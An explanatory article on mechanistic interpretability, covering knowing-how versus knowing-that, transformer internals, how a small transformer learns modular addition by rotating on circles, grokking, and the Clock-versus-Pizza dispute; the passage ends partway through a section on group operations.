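# Mechanistic interpretability and the algorithms a model cannot describe

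## Skills without statements, and what can be seen inside a network

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out a neural network's procedure from the numbers inside it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers choose a training method that adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good, rather than writing the procedure themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, calls the result an interpretability gap, meaning that people know far more about what these systems do than about how they do it.

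Being able to add is different from being able to explain how. A child who has learned column addition can work out 36 + 59 and also explain the steps, which are to add the units, write the 5 and carry the 1. Researchers have trained small networks that only add, and such a network can give the right sum every time, but it can't describe its method because it outputs only numbers. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, can also add, and they can produce explanations of how they did it, but those explanations may be false. In both cases the network has a working procedure, and finding out what it is requires looking inside the network.

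### Knowing how and knowing that

In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) distinguished knowing how from knowing that. Knowing that, also called propositional knowledge, is knowing that a statement is true, for instance that Rome is the capital of Italy. Knowing how to do something shows in doing it well. Ryle was arguing against the view that every intelligent act starts with consulting a rule, so that a chef must recite the recipe to himself before he can cook. One of his counterexamples is the wit, who makes good jokes and spots bad ones but can give no recipe for either. His main argument is a regress. Choosing the relevant rule and applying it to the case at hand can itself be done well or badly. If doing that well required consulting a further rule, that rule would also have to be chosen and applied well, and nobody could ever get started.

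This may not carry over to machines. Ryle noted that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs flawlessly, but he called neither intelligent. For him, intelligence meant meeting standards and also applying them to one's own performance and correcting lapses. A network that adds may be more like the clock. Julia Tanney also warns, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That*, that Ryle used "knowing how" and "knowing that" in a technical sense tailored to the view he was attacking, and did not mean them as names for two kinds of mental state. For networks, it is enough to say that performing a task reliably and stating truths about how one performs it are different achievements, and that a system can have either without the other.

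The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi approached the same subject through bodily skills. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) wrote of "things that we know but cannot tell". A cyclist can ride with no idea, or an entirely wrong idea, of how she keeps her balance. Such cases gave rise to the term tacit knowledge, which for a network means internal structure that guides what the network does but that it cannot describe. Polanyi also saw that an outsider can sometimes describe what the cyclist cannot. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts that make up a skill, although he thought such studies always incomplete and insisted that the cyclist knew how to ride before anyone carried them out. A researcher taking apart a trained network is in much the same position as someone conducting a motion study.

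People who are good at something can also be confidently wrong about how they do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* discusses ball players who believe they watch the ball throughout its flight, although their eyes jump ahead of it one or more times. This raises the question of whether the players lack knowledge-that about catching. Some philosophers who hold that knowledge-how is a kind of knowledge-that reply that knowing how to perform a task differs from knowing how to explain the performance, so a failure to explain does not settle what the player knows.

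A model can also describe a strategy correctly without carrying it out. *Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) tested language models on problems about Hotelling markets, a textbook setting in which rival sellers choose where to position themselves. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, described a correct strategy about 30% of the time in the standard condition but never carried one out. Across all conditions, 135 judgments produced one correct action. The later GPT-5-mini did better, and in one condition it described and executed correct strategies at the same rate, 25.9%. The samples are small and the models are no longer current, so the percentages don't measure the abilities of today's systems, but they do make it hard to treat a good description as proof of a skill.

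### Being unable to report, and what there is to report

A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own states or workings. When researchers write that a model "cannot report" its procedure, they may mean one of three things, and each needs different evidence.

Some networks have no language output. The small adding network can output only numbers, so its inability to describe its algorithm is no more informative than a pocket calculator's.

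Other networks can produce language but give a wrong account of how they work. A language model might add by some unfamiliar method and then, when a user asks how it got the answer, generate an explanation that describes carrying the 1. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it matches the computation that produced the answer, so this one would be unfaithful. Nobody could tell from the explanation alone, because carrying the 1 is a valid way to add, so showing the mismatch requires independent evidence of what the network did.

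A model that gives no true account of its workings now might be able to give one after training, so a failed interview is little evidence that it can't learn to. A more informative test is to train the model on correct descriptions of some of its workings and see whether it can then describe others that were not in the training set. Training could also fail for a reason unrelated to the model's access to itself. Barez and colleagues point to recent work suggesting that some meaningful computations inside networks have no faithful description in human language. Someone would have to invent words for those computations before a model could describe them.

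It matters just as much what the report is about. Suppose a user asks a language model for 36 + 59. The model could then report on any of the following:

- the answer, 95;
- an intermediate result, meaning a value that the network computed on the way, perhaps that the sum ends in 5;
- a disposition or preference, meaning how the model tends to behave over many cases, such as giving bare answers without working;
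- the procedure itself, meaning the steps that led from the two numbers to the sum.

A model's success at describing one of these is weak evidence that it can describe the others. A model could describe its own dispositions correctly because its training text contained descriptions of similar models, without examining its own internals. This matters when interpreting experiments on privileged access, an advantage that a model has over outside observers in describing itself. Barez and colleagues find the results mixed. In some experiments, models could sometimes detect a concept that researchers had inserted into their internal computation. In another, models were no better at estimating their own sampling temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of words is, than at estimating that of other models. The inserted concept is closest to an intermediate result and the temperature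 is a setting, so these experiments do not directly test whether models can describe their own procedures.

### How a transformer produces its next word

Most of the networks studied in this field are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced the standard way of describing them for interpretability. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", a competent transformer continues with "Rome".

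Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An embedding step turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few hundred numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. The stream does no processing itself, and Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel through which early layers pass results to later ones.

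Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head calculates how much weight to give each position up to and including the current one, then copies some information from those positions into the current one. In the example, a head at the final "in" can copy information that earlier layers wrote at "Colosseum". The second part, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. Recall of facts often depends on the MLP layers.

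Write *h* for the residual stream as it enters a layer. Leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

and hands *h″* to the next layer. Since each part only adds to the stream, the vector that comes out at the end equals the original embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have written. This is very convenient for researchers, who can ask how much each part contributed to the total. A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token, so "Rome" should score well above "Paris".

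A forward pass is one run of the network from tokens to logits, and it yields one new token. To write a sentence, the software appends each new token to the text and runs the network again. A two-digit sum may need only one pass, while explaining it takes dozens more, so the explanation is a new computation. It can draw on the text so far and, through attention, on what the network computed at earlier positions, but the design does not guarantee that it describes those computations correctly. An explanation that follows the answer is called post hoc. If the model instead writes out its reasoning first, which is called a chain of thought, the answer can depend on that reasoning.

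The number of passes also limits what researchers can explain. According to Barez and colleagues, most current methods for tracing a computation explain why a model chose one specific token, and behaviour that unfolds over many generated tokens remains hard to summarise. It is therefore easier to find out how a model reached "95" than how it came to write a paragraph about carrying.

### What researchers look for, and how they intervene

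A researcher with full access to a network can read all of its weights and activations. Weights are the numbers learned in training, such as the matrices in an MLP layer, and they stay the same whatever the input. Activations are the numbers the network computes while processing a particular input, such as the residual stream at "Colosseum" after the tenth layer. The weights are like a program, and the activations are like the values of its variables during one run. None of these numbers comes with a label, which is why Elhage and colleagues compare interpreting them to turning a compiled program back into source code that a person can read.

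A feature is a direction or unit in the activations that stands for one recognisable property. Barez and colleagues require a feature both to predict the property and to have a causal effect on behaviour. For example, a neuron (a single unit in an MLP layer) would meet both requirements if it were strongly active at the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and if it pushed the output towards blue things when a researcher increased its activation. They report that many single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often search for directions, which are fixed combinations of many neurons. Even when researchers find such a direction, the network may also represent the property elsewhere.

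A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one task. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head marks each position with the token before it. A second head, called an induction head, then uses those marks to find the position after the earlier B and copies the C from it. In a two-layer transformer with no MLP layers, these two heads are enough to produce the behaviour. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models but works on the same principle.

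Researchers test whether a suspected part of a network matters by interfering with it. In ablation, they remove part of the computation to see what depends on it. For instance, they might set an induction head's output to zero and check whether the model still continues repeated sequences. Zero has no special meaning in a network, so some researchers substitute the part's average activation over many inputs. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes this as slightly more principled.

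Ablating part of a model can do damage in several ways. The activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode that the text is English, which landmark it names and that the sentence is about a location, and removing a part can disrupt any of these. Activation patching isolates one of them by replacing an activation with one from another run. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by its saved counterpart. If the logits shift from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. What the experiment can detect depends on the choice of the other prompt. An Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would show where the model stores the language of the text, and comparing "in the city of" with "in the country of" would show what determines which fact the model retrieves.

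Patching between two prompts misses any part of the model that does the same thing in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a model completing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the parts that handle Merkel differently from Biden, but not the parts that recognise political leaders in general or make the answer a country.

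## How a small transformer adds on a clock face

One of the best-understood procedures learned by a neural network is the one a single-layer transformer uses to add whole numbers, its only task. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained this network and found from its weights and activations that it adds by rotating around a circle.

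### The task and the late jump in accuracy

The network learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. Four hours after ten o'clock, for example, is two o'clock. Nanda and colleagues used a clock with 113 positions, numbered 0 to 112. To add *a* and *b* "mod 113", one adds them as usual and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. So 50 + 80 is 17, because 130 − 113 = 17.

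The input is three tokens, *a*, *b* and an equals sign. At the equals sign, the network produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer *c*. Each number enters as a list of 113 digits, all 0 except for a single 1 whose position identifies the number. This format doesn't show that 51 comes after 50, or that people write 50 with a 5 and a 0, so the network has no columns to add or digits to carry. It has to learn how the symbols relate from solved sums alone. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), who set networks similar tasks in *Grokking*, compared this to solving a Sudoku puzzle, because the network sees part of a table and must fill in the blanks.

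The network is tiny, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and an MLP layer of 512 neurons. Nanda and colleagues trained it on a random 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible input pairs and kept the rest for testing. They trained it for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, with weight decay, which pulls every weight a little towards zero at each step, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the network's errors.

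The network soon got every training sum right by memorising the answers, but it did badly on sums it had not seen. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on those unseen sums rose to nearly 100%, although the training data had not changed. Power and colleagues had named this late jump grokking. In their most extreme example, a small transformer learned division mod 97 from half of all possible problems. It fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps but took close to a million to do as well on the others. If accuracy is the only measure, such a network seems to learn the rule quite suddenly.

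### The algorithm, step by step

The embedding turns each number into a set of angles. For a frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes the angle *w*ₖ*a*, where

*w*ₖ = 2π*k* / 113

A full turn is 2π, so with *k* = 1 each number would sit 1/113 of a turn after the one before it, like the hours on a clock. With *k* = 14, the step is 14/113 of a turn. The network uses five frequencies, *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which Nanda and colleagues call the key frequencies. It represents each angle by its cosine and sine, the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on a circle.

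The network needs the values of sines and cosines at only 113 points. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Nanda pointed out that the embedding is a lookup table, so it can store these values as easily as those of any other function of 113 inputs.

Adding 50 + 80 at *k* = 14 shows how this works, with angles measured in steps of 1/113 of a turn. The number 50 lies at 14 × 50 = 700 steps, which is six full turns and 22 steps. The number 80 lies at 14 × 80 = 1,120 steps, which is nine full turns and 103 steps. Adding the two angles gives 22 + 103 = 125 steps, or one full turn and 12 steps. The right answer, 17, also lies at 12 steps, because 14 × 17 = 238 steps is two full turns and 12 steps. Full turns don't change where a point ends up, so adding angles reduces the sum mod 113 without a separate check for whether the total is too large.

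Because the network holds cosines and sines, it can't add the angles directly. It uses the angle-addition identities from trigonometry instead:

cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) − sin(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*w*ₖ*a*) cos(*w*ₖ*b*) + cos(*w*ₖ*a*) sin(*w*ₖ*b*)

In the example, 50 has coordinates (0.341, 0.940) and 80 has (0.849, −0.528). The first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 + 0.940 × 0.528 = 0.786, and the second gives 0.619. These are the coordinates of the point at 12 steps.

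Computing these products is the hard part for a network, because matrix multiplication produces weighted sums, and no weighted sum of a number that depends on *a* and a number that depends on *b* equals their product. The network gets its products from two places. One is attention, where each head multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight. The weight each head gives to *a* is close to 0.5 plus a wave in *a* minus the same wave in *b*. In two of the four heads, the copied information is also a wave of that frequency, so the output contains products of waves. The other two heads mainly make the embedded waves larger.

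The MLP layer also produces products, which is more surprising. Its nonlinear function, called ReLU, just replaces negative numbers with zero. But in an earlier write-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), Nanda reported this approximation:

ReLU(0.5 + cos(*wa*) + cos(*wb*)) ≈ 0.71 + 0.695 cos(*wa*) + 0.695 cos(*wb*) + 0.43 cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*)

The last term is the kind of product the identities require. Different neurons contain different mixtures of these terms, and when the output weights add the neurons together, the terms that depend on only one input cancel.

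The network now has the position of *a* + *b* on each circle and needs a score for every candidate answer *c*. It uses one more identity:

cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) cos(*w*ₖ*c*) + sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) sin(*w*ₖ*c*)

In geometric terms, this takes the point for *a* + *b* and rotates it backwards by the angle of *c*. If *c* is the right answer, the point returns to angle zero, where the cosine has its maximum value of 1. The values cos(*w*ₖ*c*) and sin(*w*ₖ*c*) don't depend on the inputs, so the network can store them in its output weights, and the whole step is a weighted sum. The same weights add up the results for the five frequencies:

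logit(*c*) ≈ Σₖ αₖ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here αₖ is the weight the network gives to frequency *k*. Nanda and colleagues call the full procedure the Fourier multiplication algorithm, after Fourier analysis, the branch of mathematics that describes functions as sums of waves.

### Why the network needs several frequencies

In principle one frequency would do. As Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, note, the correct sum is the value of *c* that maximises the cosine, whichever frequency one picks. The trouble is that with one frequency it wins by almost nothing. With equal weights of 1 on all five frequencies, the terms for 50 + 80 come out as follows:

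| Candidate *c* | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

The neighbouring answer, 18, is easy to rule out. The wrong answers hardest to rule out with *k* = 14 are 9 and 25, which are each eight away from 17. Eight jumps of 14 steps make 112, one short of a full turn, so 9 and 25 lie right beside 17 on the circle and score 0.998. Every frequency has a pair of near misses like this, but the numbers differ, and for *k* = 35 they are 59 and 88. So when one frequency gives a wrong answer a high score, others usually give it a low one, as *k* = 35 does for 25. With all five frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 1 and 33, at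 only 2.59.

This gap matters because the network exponentiates logits to get probabilities, so two nearly equal logits give nearly equal probabilities. If the network put all five units of weight on a single frequency, the right answer's logit would exceed the runner-up's by about 0.008. Spreading the same weight over five frequencies makes the gap 2.41, roughly 300 times as large. A network could also widen the gap by using much larger weights, but weight decay discourages that.

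### The evidence for the algorithm

Power and colleagues had already seen a hint of circles in the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition. When they plotted the weights, repeatedly adding 8 traced a path around a ring. Nanda and colleagues found waves throughout their own network. They took the Fourier transform of the embedding, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. An embedding with no special use for waves would contain a little of all 56 possible frequencies, but this one contained substantial amounts of only six. Five were the key frequencies. The sixth played no significant part later in the network, and Nanda could not explain why.

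The weights from the neurons to the logits allowed a more specific test. If the algorithm is right, these weights should read from the neurons in only ten directions, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency. Nanda and colleagues rebuilt the weight matrix from those ten directions with an error of less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. Along each direction, the predicted wave, either cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) or sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)), accounted for 93.2% to 98.2% of the variation in the neurons' activity across all pairs of inputs.

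Most individual neurons also fit the account. For 433 of the 512, a formula using only waves of one frequency and their products explained over 85% of the variation in activity. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, such as the 44 neurons for *k* = 14, and each group affects the logits almost entirely through its own frequency.

Nanda and colleagues approximated all the network's output logits, about 1.4 million numbers, with the sum of five cosines given above. By adjusting only the five weights αₖ, they explained 95% of the variation. They then replaced the network's logits with the formula's and measured the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Lower is better, and guessing uniformly among 113 answers would give about 4.7. The replacement reduced the test loss from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The 5% that the formula leaves out therefore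 makes the answers slightly worse on balance, so it does not seem to be a second, hidden method that helps the network add.

A good fit could still describe a pattern that the network doesn't rely on, so the ablations are more important. Nanda and colleagues altered the trained network in several ways and measured the loss each time:

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.41 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their fitted formulas | 2.48 × 10⁻⁷ |
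| Keep only the cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) and sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)) parts of the neurons | 5.54 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten directions that the output weights read | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |
| Remove everything except the key frequencies from the logits | 7.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

Removing the ten directions made the network worse than uniform guessing, while removing everything else improved it. This pattern would be hard to get if the network were adding in some other way.

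Removing any one key frequency from the logits also raised the loss considerably, whereas removing any other frequency did no harm. The answers could still be right despite the higher loss, because according to the formula the four remaining cosines still peak at the right *c*, by a smaller margin. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Rangamani (2025) measured accuracy rather than loss in a recurrent network, an older design that reads tokens one at a time and updates a running state. The network had learned the same algorithm with six other frequencies. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4% or higher, but removing four reduced it to 28.3% and removing all six reduced it to 0.885%, which is chance.

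Nanda and colleagues trained the same design from four other random starting points, and each network learned the same algorithm with its own set of three or four frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53. They also varied the number of layers, the amount of training data and the size of the clock. Every network trained with weight decay that handled unseen sums correctly used some version of the method. Later researchers found that some networks combine the waves differently, and nicknamed the two methods the Clock and the Pizza.

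The formulas fit 79 of the neurons less well, and Nanda and Lieberum describe a group of neurons, active for every input, whose purpose was unclear. In a later review of the work, Nanda conceded that even this model had "some details we didn't fully understand". The evidence for the main route from inputs to answer is very strong, but the evidence that nothing else of interest happens in the network is weaker.

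### What happened during grokking

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for its parts in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They defined two measures of progress.

Restricted loss is computed using only the terms in the logits that belong to the rotation method, plus a constant. It shows how well the network would do if it relied on rotation alone. Excluded loss is computed on the training sums after deleting the five key frequencies, and shows how well the network can do from memory. Memorised answers should be spread thinly over all frequencies, so deleting five should barely affect them.

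With these measures, Nanda and colleagues divided the training into three phases:

- **Memorisation** (up to epoch 1,400). The training loss and the excluded loss fell together, while the restricted loss stayed high. The network was learning the answers without using the key frequencies.
- **Circuit formation** (epochs 1,400 to 9,400). Training and test loss hardly changed, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was coming to depend on rotation even for sums it had already memorised.
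- **Cleanup** (epochs 9,400 to 14,000). The weights shrank sharply as weight decay removed what remained of the memorised answers, and the test loss suddenly dropped.

The sudden improvement therefore came after the network had built its adding mechanism. For thousands of epochs, the remaining memorisation outweighed the mechanism on unseen sums. Nanda told AXRP that the network did much worse than random guessing on those sums during this time. To match random guessing, the network would have needed to spread its probability evenly across the possible answers for unfamiliar pairs, and nothing in training rewarded that.

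It is less certain why the network changes methods. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more sums takes more weight, while rotation takes the same amount for any number of sums, so weight decay eventually favours rotation. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Networks generalised straight away with 60% or more of the pairs in the training set, but with 10% or 20% they had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Grokking did not occur without weight decay or a similar pressure.

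Researchers need to know the final algorithm before they can compute the two measures. The measures also don't predict when the jump will come.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) suggests that the structure can appear even earlier. It examined simpler networks, without attention, trained on data that included many wrong answers. The trained networks scored 0.40% on modular addition. The researchers then measured the phase of each wave in the weights, meaning how far it is shifted, and used the phases to build idealised networks, which scored 95.8%. On this view, grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. The result also complicates knowledge-how, since Ryle tied knowing how to doing well, and these networks had much of the structure for adding but almost none of the performance. However, the researchers supplied some of the missing skill, because they knew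 what an ideal version should look like.

### A method that nobody designed

Nanda and colleagues chose the network's design, data and training objective, but they did not program it to use circles or choose the frequencies. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains the choice of frequencies as a lottery. In the two-layer networks it analyses, each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies. They all grow during training, but a frequency grows faster as it gets larger, so the one that starts out largest, and whose waves in the input and output weights are best aligned, comes to dominate the neuron. Nanda noticed something similar in the transformer, where directions that came to represent particular waves were already biased towards those waves before training.

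Chance can explain why one network uses frequency 14 and another uses frequency 40, but not why they use waves. Part of the explanation is the gap between the network's score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one. Li and colleagues proved that in certain networks with one hidden layer, every neuron uses a single frequency in the solution with the largest gap for a given size of weights. However, the proof does not show that training will find this solution. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that earlier work had not fully explained why training leads to waves, and tries to derive them from statistics of the training data.

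Nanda told AXRP that it took "a week and a half of staring at the weights" to work out what the network was doing, and another week or two to refine the account. He called the method "emphatically not obvious in foresight", though it seems natural in hindsight and at least one other researcher thought of it independently.

Asking the network would not have saved any of that time, because it can output only the numbers 0 to 112 and so cannot describe an angle or a cosine.

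## How researchers check that they have the right algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the rotation method by studying a network's weights until a pattern made sense. An account found this way can be convincing but wrong, or right only by luck. To know that the network adds by rotation, researchers need evidence they would have been unlikely to get if it worked some other way. Barez and colleagues describe similar recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable. Researchers have several tests for this, some much harder to pass than others.

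### From a pattern to a proof

A pattern in the weights or activations is the weakest evidence for an algorithm. If a network's embedding places the numbers around a circle, that is a good reason to suspect that it adds by rotation, but the circle doesn't show what the later layers do with it. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two networks whose embeddings both formed almost perfect circles and argued that the networks added in different ways.

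A successful prediction is stronger evidence. For example, Nanda and colleagues expected to find ten directions in the output weights, and they did. The evidence is weaker if a rival account would also have led them to expect those directions.

Ablation is a stronger check still, and in Nanda and colleagues' network it confirmed that addition depends on those ten directions. But ablation shows only that a part matters, not what it does, so researchers who disagree about what a neuron computes will both expect the network to perform worse without it.

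In a replacement test, researchers replace a component with the formula that is supposed to describe it and check whether the formula produces the right numbers. The formulas did so when Nanda and colleagues replaced 433 neurons. A formula may still match a neuron's output without explaining how the weights produce it, and good average performance can hide rare inputs on which the formula fails. In large language models, the substitutes reproduce only part of the original computation.

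The most demanding test turns the explanation into a mathematical proof about the network's accuracy. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 small transformers that read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Running such a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but this takes a lot of computation. A correct explanation should make most of that computation unnecessary.

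Their explanation is that the attention head gives far more weight to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. A computer program uses this explanation to calculate a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The program assumes that any part of the network the explanation doesn't cover reduces accuracy as much as it possibly could, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. A false explanation can therefore make the bound uselessly low, but it can't push the bound above the true accuracy.

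| Type of proof | How much of the explanation it uses | Approximate number of calculations | Average proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Splits the network into parts and checks each exhaustively | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the account of what the parts do | 2 million | 70.2% |

The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer calculations than brute force and loses less than five percentage points. This would be very hard to achieve without finding real structure in the network. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes criteria for good explanations in this field, points out that the method rewards accuracy and simplicity together. For example, a complete list of the network's answers would be perfectly accurate but save no work.

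The proved accuracy drops to 70.2% in the shortest of these proofs, although the networks are right 99.92% of the time. Gross and colleagues trace much of the difficulty to small leftover errors with no visible structure. These errors are minor in practice, but a proof has to allow for all of them pushing in the same harmful direction, and the worst case grows quickly from one component to the next. A high bound is therefore strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound may come from these errors, so it is only weak evidence against one. Nobody has shown that such proofs can work for a large language model.

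### The Clock and the Pizza

Researchers have had to revise their first description of how networks do modular addition, which shows why the harder tests are needed. Zhong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add mod 59. Some had ordinary attention, like Nanda and colleagues' network, and others had attention fixed so that *a* and *b* always received equal weight. Fixing the weights stops attention from multiplying the two inputs, and the rotation method, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock, needs that multiplication.

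They found that the fixed-attention network used a different method, the Pizza. It also starts by placing *a* and *b* on a circle, but then it simply averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at

cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)/2)]

The part in square brackets gives a direction that depends only on *a* + *b*. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum therefore lie on one line through the centre, and the lines for different sums divide the disc into slices.

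The angle in the brackets is half the one the network needs. Doubling it takes only absolute values, thanks to the approximation |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| ≈ cos 2*t*, and ReLU neurons can easily produce those. The two methods then give these logits for each frequency:

Clock: cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*ₖ(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On an ordinary 12-hour clock with *k* = 1, the correct answer 4 would receive these logits:

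| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 + 3 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 12 + 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 11 + 5 | 1 | 0 |

On a clock, eleven and five are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre. One and seven have the same midpoint but a different sum, so the Pizza method can't distinguish the two pairs. No two numbers are exactly opposite on a circle of 59, but some nearly are. The network compensates by using several circles, since a pair that is nearly opposite on one is usually not on another. The fixed-attention network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three.

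Zhong and colleagues used two measurements to tell the Pizza and Clock methods apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of *a* and in the embedding of *b*. The responses are identical in the Pizza method, because the network adds the two embeddings first, and generally differ in the Clock method. The fixed-attention network scored 99.37% and the ordinary one 33.36%. Distance irrelevance measures how much the correct answer's logit varies among pairs with the same difference *a* − *b*, relative to its variation over all pairs. A low score suggests the Pizza method, because its extra factor depends on that difference. The fixed-attention network scored 0.17 and the ordinary one 0.85.

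They also compared the formulas directly. When only one circle was left in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits, but the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who knew only the Clock formula might have taken 75% as confirmation that the network used it and attributed the rest to noise.

Even the Pizza account left a gap. Zhong and colleagues showed that the MLP layer doubles the angle by running it on every input, which doesn't explain how its neurons manage it. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, found that the neurons approximate an integral, much as a student estimates the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. If there were infinitely many neurons, with phases *φ* spread evenly around the circle, their sum would be exactly

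∫ ReLU(cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b*)/2 + *φ*)) cos(*w*ₖ*c* + 2*φ*) d*φ* = ⅔ cos(*w*ₖ(*a* + *b* − *c*))

where *φ* runs from −π to π. This explains an otherwise odd pattern in the weights, which is that the phase of each neuron's output is almost exactly twice the phase of its input. Yip and colleagues then used the integral to calculate a limit on the layer's error without trying every pair of numbers, so their account also passed a version of the proof test.

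In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) question whether the Clock and the Pizza are separate algorithms. They took one trained network of each type from those Zhong and colleagues had released, grouped the neurons by frequency, and examined the numbers entering them. If attention had finished adding the angles, as the Clock account says, the points given by these numbers would lie on the edge of a circle. In both networks the points filled a disc, as averaging would produce. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, does not occur naturally.

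Zhong and colleagues' measurements still show a difference between the two networks' outputs. But Yip and colleagues found that networks using the Pizza method can produce logits more like the Clock's, because these networks add waves at twice each key frequency to help with nearly opposite pairs. The outputs therefore do not reliably show which steps produced them. Much of Nanda and colleagues' account does not depend on this dispute, since their ablations tested the waves that the output weights use, not the point at which attention's part of the computation ends.

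### A dispute over reordering five objects

A similar disagreement arose over a harder task. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine reorderings of five objects. There are 120 such reorderings, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as a single reordering, which the network had to output. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. The numbers on a clock also form a group, so a method that works for every group would include rotation as a special case.

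Chughtai and colleagues proposed such a method. It represents each element *a* by a matrix *ρ*(*a*), chosen so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining two elements. The network looks up *ρ*(*a*) and *ρ*(*b*), multiplies them, and scores each candidate *c* by

logit(*c*) = trace of *ρ*(*a*) *ρ*(*b*) *ρ*(*c*⁻¹)

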